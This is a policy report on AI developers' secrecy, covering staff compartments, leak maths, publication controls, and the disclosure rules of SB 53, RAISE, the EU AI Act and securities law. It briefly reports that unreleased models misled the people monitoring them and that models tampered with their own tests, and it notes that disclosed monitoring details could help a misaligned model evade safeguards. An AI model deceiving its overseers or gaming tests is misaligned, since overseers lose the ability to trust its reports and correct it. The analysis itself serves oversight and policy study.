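The employee who found that a model helps with nerve agents has a fairly good case under SB 53. Her job is to test for such dangers, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical weapons that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. She doesn't have to prove that her managers broke a law, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. She might not have reasonable cause if they fixed the problem before release.

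Suppose a colleague on the training team learns that an unreleased model can do a year's worth of AI research in a month. The company has hurt nobody and told no lies. This secret is relevant to safety, since almost any outside forecaster would want to know it. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include fast research, and the colleague may not be one of the employees the law protects. The SEC rule would help only if the company might have misled investors, and the EU directive only if the company might have broken EU law. Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

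The federal bill would protect the colleague in more cases, because it covers employees in any job and its definition of danger doesn't list particular kinds of harm. But the requirement that the danger be "substantial and specific" would still be an obstacle. Faster research might lead to many dangers without posing a specific one, so a court could decide that the colleague had reported a trend rather than a specific danger.

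SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company falsely and publicly denied that its model could help with chemical weapons, employees would have a violation to report, but the company could avoid this by saying nothing.

### The employers' case for confidentiality

Developers share sensitive information with thousands of employees and can't do so safely if each of them is free to decide later what to publish. An employee who sees only part of a project can also misunderstand it. A tester may think managers ignored her result when another team had already added a safeguard. To correct her in public, the company might have to describe that safeguard, which would help people get around it.

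Theft is also a real danger. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while he was involved with technology companies in China. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking files about its Grok models before he joined OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the following month, but a judge dismissed the first version of that suit because xAI had not pointed to misconduct by OpenAI itself.

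Lawsuits like these can also deter employees from copying documents to support a warning, since doing so involves some of the same actions as copying them for a rival. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers disclosing secrets to officials and lawyers, so someone who takes far more files than a report needs may still face a claim.

Employers can also justify some non-disparagement agreements. When a company fires someone, it often can't give its side without revealing private facts about other employees, so it pays severance to let both sides move on. The standard severance letters that lawyers write for start-ups often include a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy clause. The secrecy clause mainly stops other departing employees from demanding the same amount.

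These arguments justify NDAs that cover training methods, security and model weights. They offer much less support for a lifelong ban on criticism that uses only public facts, because such criticism gives nothing to a thief or a competitor. A company can also keep a severance amount confidential while letting the former employee say that a non-disparagement agreement exists. The "Right to Warn" signers accepted that companies need to protect their trade secrets, so they disagreed with employers mostly about what should happen when a secret concerns a serious risk and the internal channels have failed.

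Barnes supported an idea that would give outsiders some information before that point. A developer would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of capability, and employees could anonymously attach public corrections to them. The employee with the ignored test could warn readers that a marked safety claim was misleading without describing the chemistry. If her team were small, her managers might still guess that she wrote the warning, and a developer with something to hide could choose not to mark the statement.

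## Staffing practices that limit who knows

Confidentiality contracts mostly let developers penalize people after a secret is out. Developers also try to prevent leaks by telling fewer people or by making the people they tell less likely to talk.

### Information tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI hides some projects from most of its staff through a practice known as "information tenting". This is a form of compartmentalisation, which limits each piece of information to the employees who need it for their work. The Financial Times described the practice in July 2025, citing several people close to the company.

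OpenAI gives each sensitive project a "tent" limited to employees it has "read in", a term intelligence agencies use for briefing someone on a secret programme. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the separation between teams covered code, data and conversations.

The best-known tent covered o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* says that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office, so they had to know whether a colleague was in the tent before mentioning it there. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* says instead that employees needed access before they could discuss o1 with the people building it. Under either version, someone could work at OpenAI for months without learning what o1 could do.

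OpenAI also kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, required fingerprint scans to enter some areas, and blocked connections to outside networks unless someone had explicitly approved them.

Staff found the early version of tenting hard to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Teams had more trouble collaborating, and development slowed. OpenAI later divided the information more finely, so that more people could learn what they needed for their work without learning the rest. With this approach, fewer people know everything and fewer are held up by missing information, but managers have more work because they have to decide what each person needs.

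Press accounts linked the clampdown to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a rival model in January 2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* notes that OpenAI had been tightening its security since 2024 and sped up after that release. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. But tenting does little to prevent distillation, because anyone can collect answers from a model that is on sale. It better protects things customers never see, such as training methods and the test results of unreleased models. OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

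### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, has kept its secrets largely by staying small. It had about 20 employees in 2025 and discouraged them from naming it on LinkedIn, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing The Wall Street Journal. One source told the Journal that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks mobile and Wi-Fi signals, before entering the office. The Tel Aviv office had no sign, according to CTech's *Safe Superintelligence is valued at $32B*. SSI recruited there by word of mouth between friends, without headhunters or agencies.

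SSI seems to have had few internal barriers. An industry executive said in Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* that everyone worked on a common project, with no team leaders and no real separation between the Tel Aviv and Palo Alto offices. If that is right, SSI's approach was nearly the reverse of OpenAI's tents, because it admitted few people but let them see most of the work. A worried employee would have been well placed to judge whether the work was dangerous, but speaking out anonymously would have been much harder because only about 20 people could have been the source.

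SSI has since grown to more than 50 employees, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. Nvidia invested in the company in July 2026 after getting "rare access" to its research, according to SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). At the time, SSI was worth $32 billion and had released no notable models or papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In August, Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said its first language model was about a week away. The technical claims about the model that circulated that month were mostly speculation. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, an October survey of new AI labs, puts SSI's total funding at $8 billion and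 mentions no release of the model.

SSI's fundraising is surprising because investors usually pay for progress they have heard about. Sutskever's reputation explains much of it, and the Nvidia deal suggests that a company can also raise money by showing its work privately to a few investors, though this adds to the number of people who know about it. SSI is also less unusual than it looks. Singh cites figures from The Economist showing that fewer than 35% of 29 research labs founded over two years had released a commercial product.

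### How headcount affects a secret

Conjecture's formula for leaks can also be written with p as the chance that one person leaks in a given year. A secret known to N people who act independently then survives the year with this probability:

(1 − p)^N

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the secret has an 82% chance of lasting the year among 20 people, 61% among 50, and under 1% among 500. Among 20 people, its chance of lasting three years is only 55%.

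Nobody has measured p for AI developers. The best-known attempt to measure it anywhere comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to know whether enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he gave the chance L that a conspiracy fails within t years as:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year, and e is the mathematical constant.

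Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes counted up to 30,000 people who might have known about it, and it stayed secret for about six years. If exposure within six years was as likely as not, then e^(−6φ) = 0.5, which makes φ about 0.116 and p about four in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave a similar value of p. A scandal over faulty forensic science at the FBI gave a value about 60 times higher. Grimes thought about 500 people could have known of that one.

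Grimes used the lowest of the three estimates, the one most favourable to conspirators. Even so, a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people would have had a 95% chance of exposure within four years. A plot could include at most about 2,500 people if it were to last five years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure.

Critics objected that Grimes estimated p from three scandals that all came to light, so he may have put it too high. His headcounts push the estimate down. His figure of 30,000 for PRISM is roughly the NSA's whole workforce, and most of them probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation makes p 100 times higher. The formula also limits the chance of exposure in the first year to 63%, even if a million people know, because φ can't exceed 1.

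In February 2025 Meta told The Verge that it had recently fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information with outsiders. That was about 0.027% of its roughly 74,000 employees. The figure is only a rough guide to how often employees leak, because it leaves out everyone Meta didn't catch, the period it covers is unclear, and most of Meta's staff had no major secret to leak.

The table uses the simple formula to show how likely a secret is to survive one year under each estimate.

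| Yearly chance that one person leaks | 20 people | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustration) | 82% | 61% | 0.7% | About 0% |
| 0.027% (Meta's dismissals) | 99% | 99% | 87% | 26% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest estimate) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |

Because the formula gives such different results for 500 people, it can't show whether a particular developer is hiding something. It is more useful for comparing a small group with a large one at the same company.

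### Why people don't leak independently

Employees of one company have the same managers, read the same internal messages and often own the same shares, so their willingness to talk rises and falls together. A loyal workforce can therefore keep a secret that the simple formula predicts will almost certainly leak. Suppose that in half of all years morale is good and nobody leaks, while in the other half each person has a 2% chance of leaking. The average is still 1%, but a secret known to 500 people has about a 50% chance of surviving the year, compared with less than 1% if people leaked independently.

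When morale collapses, many employees may talk to reporters at once, as the sources for the November 2026 Axios report did. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* recounts that several of them felt executives had become out of touch with the dangers. A first leak also makes later ones safer, because the next person only has to confirm what a reporter already knows.

Employees also differ in how much they know about a secret project. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them didn't know they were helping to make a bomb, so far fewer people could have revealed the secret than worked on the project. The American public learned the project's purpose only after the bombing of Hiroshima, but Soviet spies had already been sending home details of the design. A rival or a foreign government could likewise learn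 an AI developer's secrets years before the press does.

### Vetting and dismissals

Developers can reduce the chance that any one employee leaks by choosing carefully whom they hire. OpenAI began vetting staff more closely when it tightened security, according to the Financial Times. Daniel Gross, then chief executive of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Reuters in 2024 that the company spent hours checking whether candidates had "good character".

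Governments vet people for secret work partly by checking their foreign contacts, which is sensitive in an industry that depends on immigrants. City AM noted that many of Silicon Valley's technical staff are of Asian descent and that the fear of espionage had raised concerns about xenophobia. Vetting can also exclude the wrong people. An applicant who once reported a former employer to a regulator may look like a risk to a company worried about leaks, even if she would never pass anything to a competitor.

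Dismissals show the remaining staff that they can lose their jobs for leaking. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher over alleged leaks. Two months later, Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures companies would need on the way to AGI. He said he had removed anything sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which was normal at OpenAI at the time. By his account, when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this wasn't a secret, because OpenAI had talked publicly about similar dates.

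Aschenbrenner believed the real reason OpenAI fired him was a memo about poor security that he had shared with board members. He said the company told him when it fired him that the memo was a major reason. He also said its human resources staff had told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the incident he mentioned and told the board about it before he joined.

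Neither side has published the document, so outsiders can't know whether it contained a real secret. He may have broken a rule that OpenAI didn't usually enforce, which would be consistent with both accounts. If a company punishes only some breaches, staff can't easily tell which ones it will tolerate, and a cautious researcher may stop asking outsiders to check safety work.

### Approval to publish

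Google DeepMind has also made it harder for researchers to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release. Authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," referring to the architecture Google published in 2017. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company blocked some papers entirely.

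Delaying publication of a better training method by six months protects Google from competitors and does the public little harm. The Financial Times also reported a more troubling case, in which a current employee said DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini, Google's main model, was less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. The same employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind replied that it does not block papers about security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

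If the employee was right about the Gemini paper, the same approval process that protects trade secrets also hid a safety comparison. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because they would see no paper whether it was blocked or never written.

### Non-competes and travel limits

Employees who leave take what they know with them, but a non-compete agreement stops them from joining a rival for a set period. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's staff in Britain had non-competes lasting six months for some who worked on Gemini and up to a year for some senior researchers. DeepMind kept paying them while they waited. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone from DeepMind contacted him every week in despair, asking how to escape. Google said that it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line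 with market standards.

During a year-long non-compete, much of what a researcher knows can go out of date, and more of it does when the field moves faster. But California refuses to enforce almost all non-competes, so Google can use them far more easily in London than at its headquarters. The agreements delay what rivals learn, but they do little to stop researchers from talking to journalists or regulators. They may have no effect on what the public learns, except that researchers who are still being paid have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

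The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, because officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about the country's progress or that the US might detain them to use in negotiations. People who went anyway reportedly had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities when they returned. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and could not travel abroad freely.

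Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the Journal described instructions rather than a formal ban. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and much about how it trains them, but a company that shares a finished method can still worry about what its staff might say about the next one. Travel limits also prevent informal conversations at conferences, where researchers from rival countries could learn what safety problems the others have encountered.

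### The cost to safety

Whistleblower laws help only if somebody knows enough to report wrongdoing. An employee who finds that a model gives real help with making a nerve agent can't tell that the company is acting recklessly unless she also knows that managers plan to release the model and that no other team has added a safeguard. If three different teams each know only one of these facts, each may see nothing alarming.

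Dividing secret work into compartments quickly reduces the number of people who know about all of it. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and picks 50 of them at random for each of three compartments. The expected number in all three is 1,000 × 0.05³, or about 0.13, so probably nobody belongs to all of them. Real companies don't assign people at random, and related projects share staff, so the true number would be higher. But the people most likely to see everything are senior executives, who made the decisions that a whistleblower would be reporting.

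Executives may not tell the board everything either. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI's staff had not expected the launch to be nearly as important as it was, so the company may not have thought it worth a meeting. Still, a board that isn't told about launches would find it hard to ask about unreleased models.

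Compartments can also cause accidents. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman described how the US Army kept workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant ignorant of how the atomic bomb worked. Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist, saw them handling uranium solutions dangerously. The plant's managers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that water slows neutrons and so makes a much smaller amount dangerous. Feynman went to Oak Ridge and found unsafe storage. He told the officers that Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb, could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff learned the physics, and the Army agreed within minutes.

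An AI developer could make a similar mistake. A team that gives a model access to internal systems may not know that another team has seen the model tamper with its tests. Nobody might have thought to warn the engineers who needed to know, because their work had nothing to do with safety research.

### The security case for compartments

The Manhattan Project also provides evidence for compartmentalization. Los Alamos was its most open site because the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists discuss one another's work. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who worked there, gave the Soviet Union important details of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs had passed security checks, so vetting alone was not enough. He would have had much less to give away if he had known only his own part of the calculations.

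Even a loyal employee of an AI developer can be the source of a leak, because a thief who steals the password of a researcher with broad access can open everything that researcher can. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the think tank RAND recommended that developers keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and set up programmes to detect insider threats. Someone who steals weights can run the model without its safeguards, which could be worse for the public than not hearing about a test result.

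Compartments also make leaks easier to trace, which deters people who would sell secrets, but they make whistleblowers easier to trace too.

The security argument for limiting who knows is strongest for weights and training methods and much weaker for safety findings. An engineer can learn that a model sometimes tampers with its tests without getting access to the weights or the training code. A developer could therefore restrict the technology to small groups and share its safety findings with all technical staff, leaving out details that would help an attacker. This would make the findings more likely to leak. A leak would hurt the company commercially, by embarrassing it and possibly showing rivals how advanced the model is, but it would not make the weights easier to steal.

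## What the law makes developers report

A developer may have a legal duty to tell a government office or the public about a model, even if few of its own employees know about it. California and New York have passed laws that create such duties for frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act creates similar duties, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Developers that sell shares to the public must also comply with securities law.

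The table shows what the three AI regimes require. A "framework" is a developer's own written rules for managing the most serious risks. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Regime | What the developer reports | Who receives it | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework | Everyone | Permanently online; changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
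| SB 53 | Transparency report on a new model | Everyone | At or before release | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Only anonymised totals, from 2027 |
| SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | No |
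| RAISE | Framework and transparency report | Everyone | As in California | Yes, with redactions |
| RAISE | Critical safety incident | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only anonymised totals, from 2028 |
| RAISE | Summary of risks from internal use | The same office | Normally every three months | No |
| EU code | Framework and model reports | EU AI Office | Model report by the time the model goes on the market | Summaries at most |
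| EU code | Serious incident | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have to publish a framework or send summaries of internal risks. Safe Superintelligence had no known product in October 2026, so it probably falls below the revenue threshold and has to do neither, however capable its models are.

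The law concerns catastrophic risk, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

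Each large developer writes its own framework, which must explain how it decides that a capability is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The developer chooses how to do these things, but it must then follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. The bill once required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

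The transparency report on a new model need not contain much. A smaller frontier developer only has to give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement, so the law mostly made compulsory what the best-known developers already did.

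Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This lets readers know that information was withheld, but the rule doesn't cover facts that the developer never put in the document.

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If spies copied an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report it.

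The definition is broader for deception. Even if nobody is harmed, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In November 2026, sources told Axios that unreleased models sometimes misled the people monitoring them. The companies had to report this only if it happened outside such tests and showed that increase in risk.

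Developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries through a confidential state portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual report on the incidents. The law doesn't require it to report on the summaries, so the public might never learn even how many developers had found a serious risk in their internal models.

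### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies the main definitions in California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the text, is stricter than SB 53 in several ways.

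A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened, or of learning enough to make that belief reasonable, so it can't extend the deadline by putting off the conclusion. Internal-use summaries are due quarterly unless the new office agrees to another schedule, whereas a California developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state. Each repeat violation can bring a penalty of up to $3 million. The office can also add reporting rules without new legislation.

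Large developers must register with the office every two years. New York will learn from the register which companies to watch, but developers don't have to list their models in it.

RAISE is weaker in other respects. It has no whistleblower protections like those in SB 53, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. If staff in San Francisco trained a model and used it on servers in Texas, RAISE might not require a report until the company released the model.

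### The EU code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The code of practice sets out how developers that sign it can meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

A developer's model report is much more detailed than an American summary. It includes evaluation results and an account of how the developer has used the model, including to build, oversee or test other models (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). The AI Office therefore learns something about the internal use of a model that is also on sale. The public learns less, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only when this is necessary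 to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Models that are never released

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party for use, which doesn't include sharing it with an outside evaluator. Anthropic almost certainly met this condition when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. It had already been using the model internally for six weeks, and SB 53 didn't require it to tell the public about the model during that time.

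Anthropic might never have to issue a transparency report for Model 2, which it had no plans to release. California officials could learn of the model from a quarterly summary, but the public learned of it from a risk report that Anthropic publishes under its own policy.

The quarterly duty also has gaps. A developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state receives only what the developer has chosen to assess under its own framework. Both American laws also require the framework to cover how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively", which might refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results.

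They also describe how a model can change between reports. A company might assess it in January, then spend February training it further on company code and connecting it to new tools. Each change might be too small to require disclosure under the company's own criteria, yet by March the model could be much more capable. The next summary would arrive on time, but officials would see only the company's conclusions, without the test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them.

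A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and even model weights. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have few clues about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

European law is harder to interpret. The AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", but it refers to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. However, one of the Act's recitals (introductory passages that guide interpretation) treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that goes into service. The same recital exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers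 most general-purpose models that companies use internally for real work.

Yet they also expect regulators to receive mainly the high-level framework for such models, because the detailed model report is required only if the model is placed on the market. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, since if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the developer should owe the detailed report as well. Until the AI Office or a court settles the question, a developer that wants secrecy has an argument for not filing the detailed report, though filing it would be the cautious choice.

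### A proposal for reporting on internal models

Charnock and colleagues tried to specify what a useful report on internal models would contain. They count a model as internal if it does "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can also use it. Each of their four categories carries a risk for the developer or the public.

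| Category | What the developer would disclose | What outsiders could judge | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on AI research tests; share of computing used to run them | How fast AI is improving inside the company | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to race |
| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work on training code experts review | How far an accident could spread | Reveals valuable working methods and may attract criticism |
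| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, and results of misalignment tests | Whether the safeguards are adequate | Could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how staff respond to bad behaviour | Whether the company can control what it uses | May embarrass the company and discourage it from examining itself |

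Charnock and colleagues would handle most of these risks by giving the public a general account and giving the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. For instance, a developer could tell the public that it monitors its models' actions but show only an evaluator how the monitor works. It could also give regulators the details of a new model family first and publish them after a delay.

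This works well for safeguards, where the harm comes from revealing details, but less well for capabilities. Even a rounded figure could alarm competitors if it showed a rise in the share of computing that goes to internal models. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures confidential where they might intensify a race.

They want a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They suggest that developers unwilling to disclose everything start with four items: how far internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, which safeguards apply, what behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, and what share of the changes to its training systems human experts review. The capability comparison would narrow the knowledge gap most.

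Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, because a false statement is risky only if someone can find out that it was false. For a model that never leaves the company, finding out may require an inspection or a whistleblower.

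### What a company must tell investors

Securities law protects people who buy shares, but anyone can read the filings it requires. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which describes its business, finances and main risks. SEC staff may ask for clearer figures or fuller warnings before the sale. Investors can sue if the registration statement misstates a material fact, or omits one that the company had to include or that readers needed to avoid being misled.

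Under the standard definition, which the US Supreme Court gave in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company.

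This test resembles the definition of a safety-relevant secret, but the reasonable person here is an investor, so the two can give different results. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer. The expected number of deaths is 1,000. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, shareholders' expected loss is $1 billion, or 0.1% of their investment, which is less than many share prices move in a day. A court might still find the risk material, since judges don't apply a fixed percentage, but the company's lawyers could make a serious case that it isn't.

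Many facts that matter greatly to investors are little help in judging danger. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and in the public version of October 26. A week later the company filled in the table, which totaled $895.4 billion.

Securities law also leaves gaps between filings. A listed company must report every quarter and announce certain events within days, including a material cybersecurity incident, but those events don't include discovering a dangerous capability. In *Basic*, the Court noted that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. For Google, information about one model is material only if it matters to shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, whose business is much larger than any one model.

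### Anthropic's amended S-1

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that sharply accelerates the company's own progress. In an amendment on November 2, 2026, the company told investors that it might soon reach this threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It warned that AI could speed up model development so much that the company could not develop and test safety measures in time. It also admitted that it had not always noticed such accelerations promptly.

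On November 10, Anthropic stated in another amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. Investors therefore learned that Anthropic's forecast had changed, which is less informative than a measurement of how much its existing models were speeding up research. Between the two amendments, METR had said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, but the timing alone doesn't show that this criticism prompted the change.

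Legal caution is another possible reason for updating the wording. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim that Alphabet had misled them by presenting a security problem as a hypothetical risk when it had already happened. A company could face the same complaint if it warns that it "may" cross a threshold it has already crossed.

Securities law was effective here because faster research is central to Anthropic's business. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), read the October version as saying that the company planned to use AI to build better AI and would lose to rivals if it failed. An investor would want to know how that plan was going. SB 53, by contrast, doesn't count fast research as a catastrophic risk.

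Mowshowitz also found that the October filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and what safety would cost Anthropic. Companies usually have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, because a warning helps them defend against later lawsuits. But they also want to sell shares, and a warning can be legally adequate without making clear how serious the danger is.

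### The White House's unpublished framework

A government can learn a great deal about a model without the public learning anything. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

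The order ties the 30-day period to the planned release date, so a developer that never intends to release a model has no obvious point at which to offer access. The order also would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon, since the tests measure hacking ability.

Officials finished the framework by early August. Citing three people familiar with the discussions, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details. Nvidia staff attended the briefings, but companies without an invitation learned nothing about the contents. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

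The White House declined to explain the secrecy to Axios. The order gives some reasons for confidentiality, since it requires protection for developers' intellectual property and against insider threats. A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy, arguing that the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on new capabilities. He said these could help with both cyberattack and defence, and that the government would want to keep them private anyway. He also doubted that there was much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

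These are good reasons to classify the test questions and a model's detailed results, but weaker reasons to hide which models the framework covers, what companies promise, or what happens if a model does badly. The same Semafor column conceded that medicines and cars aren't tested in secret, and that hiding the whole process does little for public confidence.

Critics on the left and right called for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objected that the companies that had read the rules were large and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CBS that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law.

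As of September 10, the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models or said when it might, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but the public could not tell what the testers had found.

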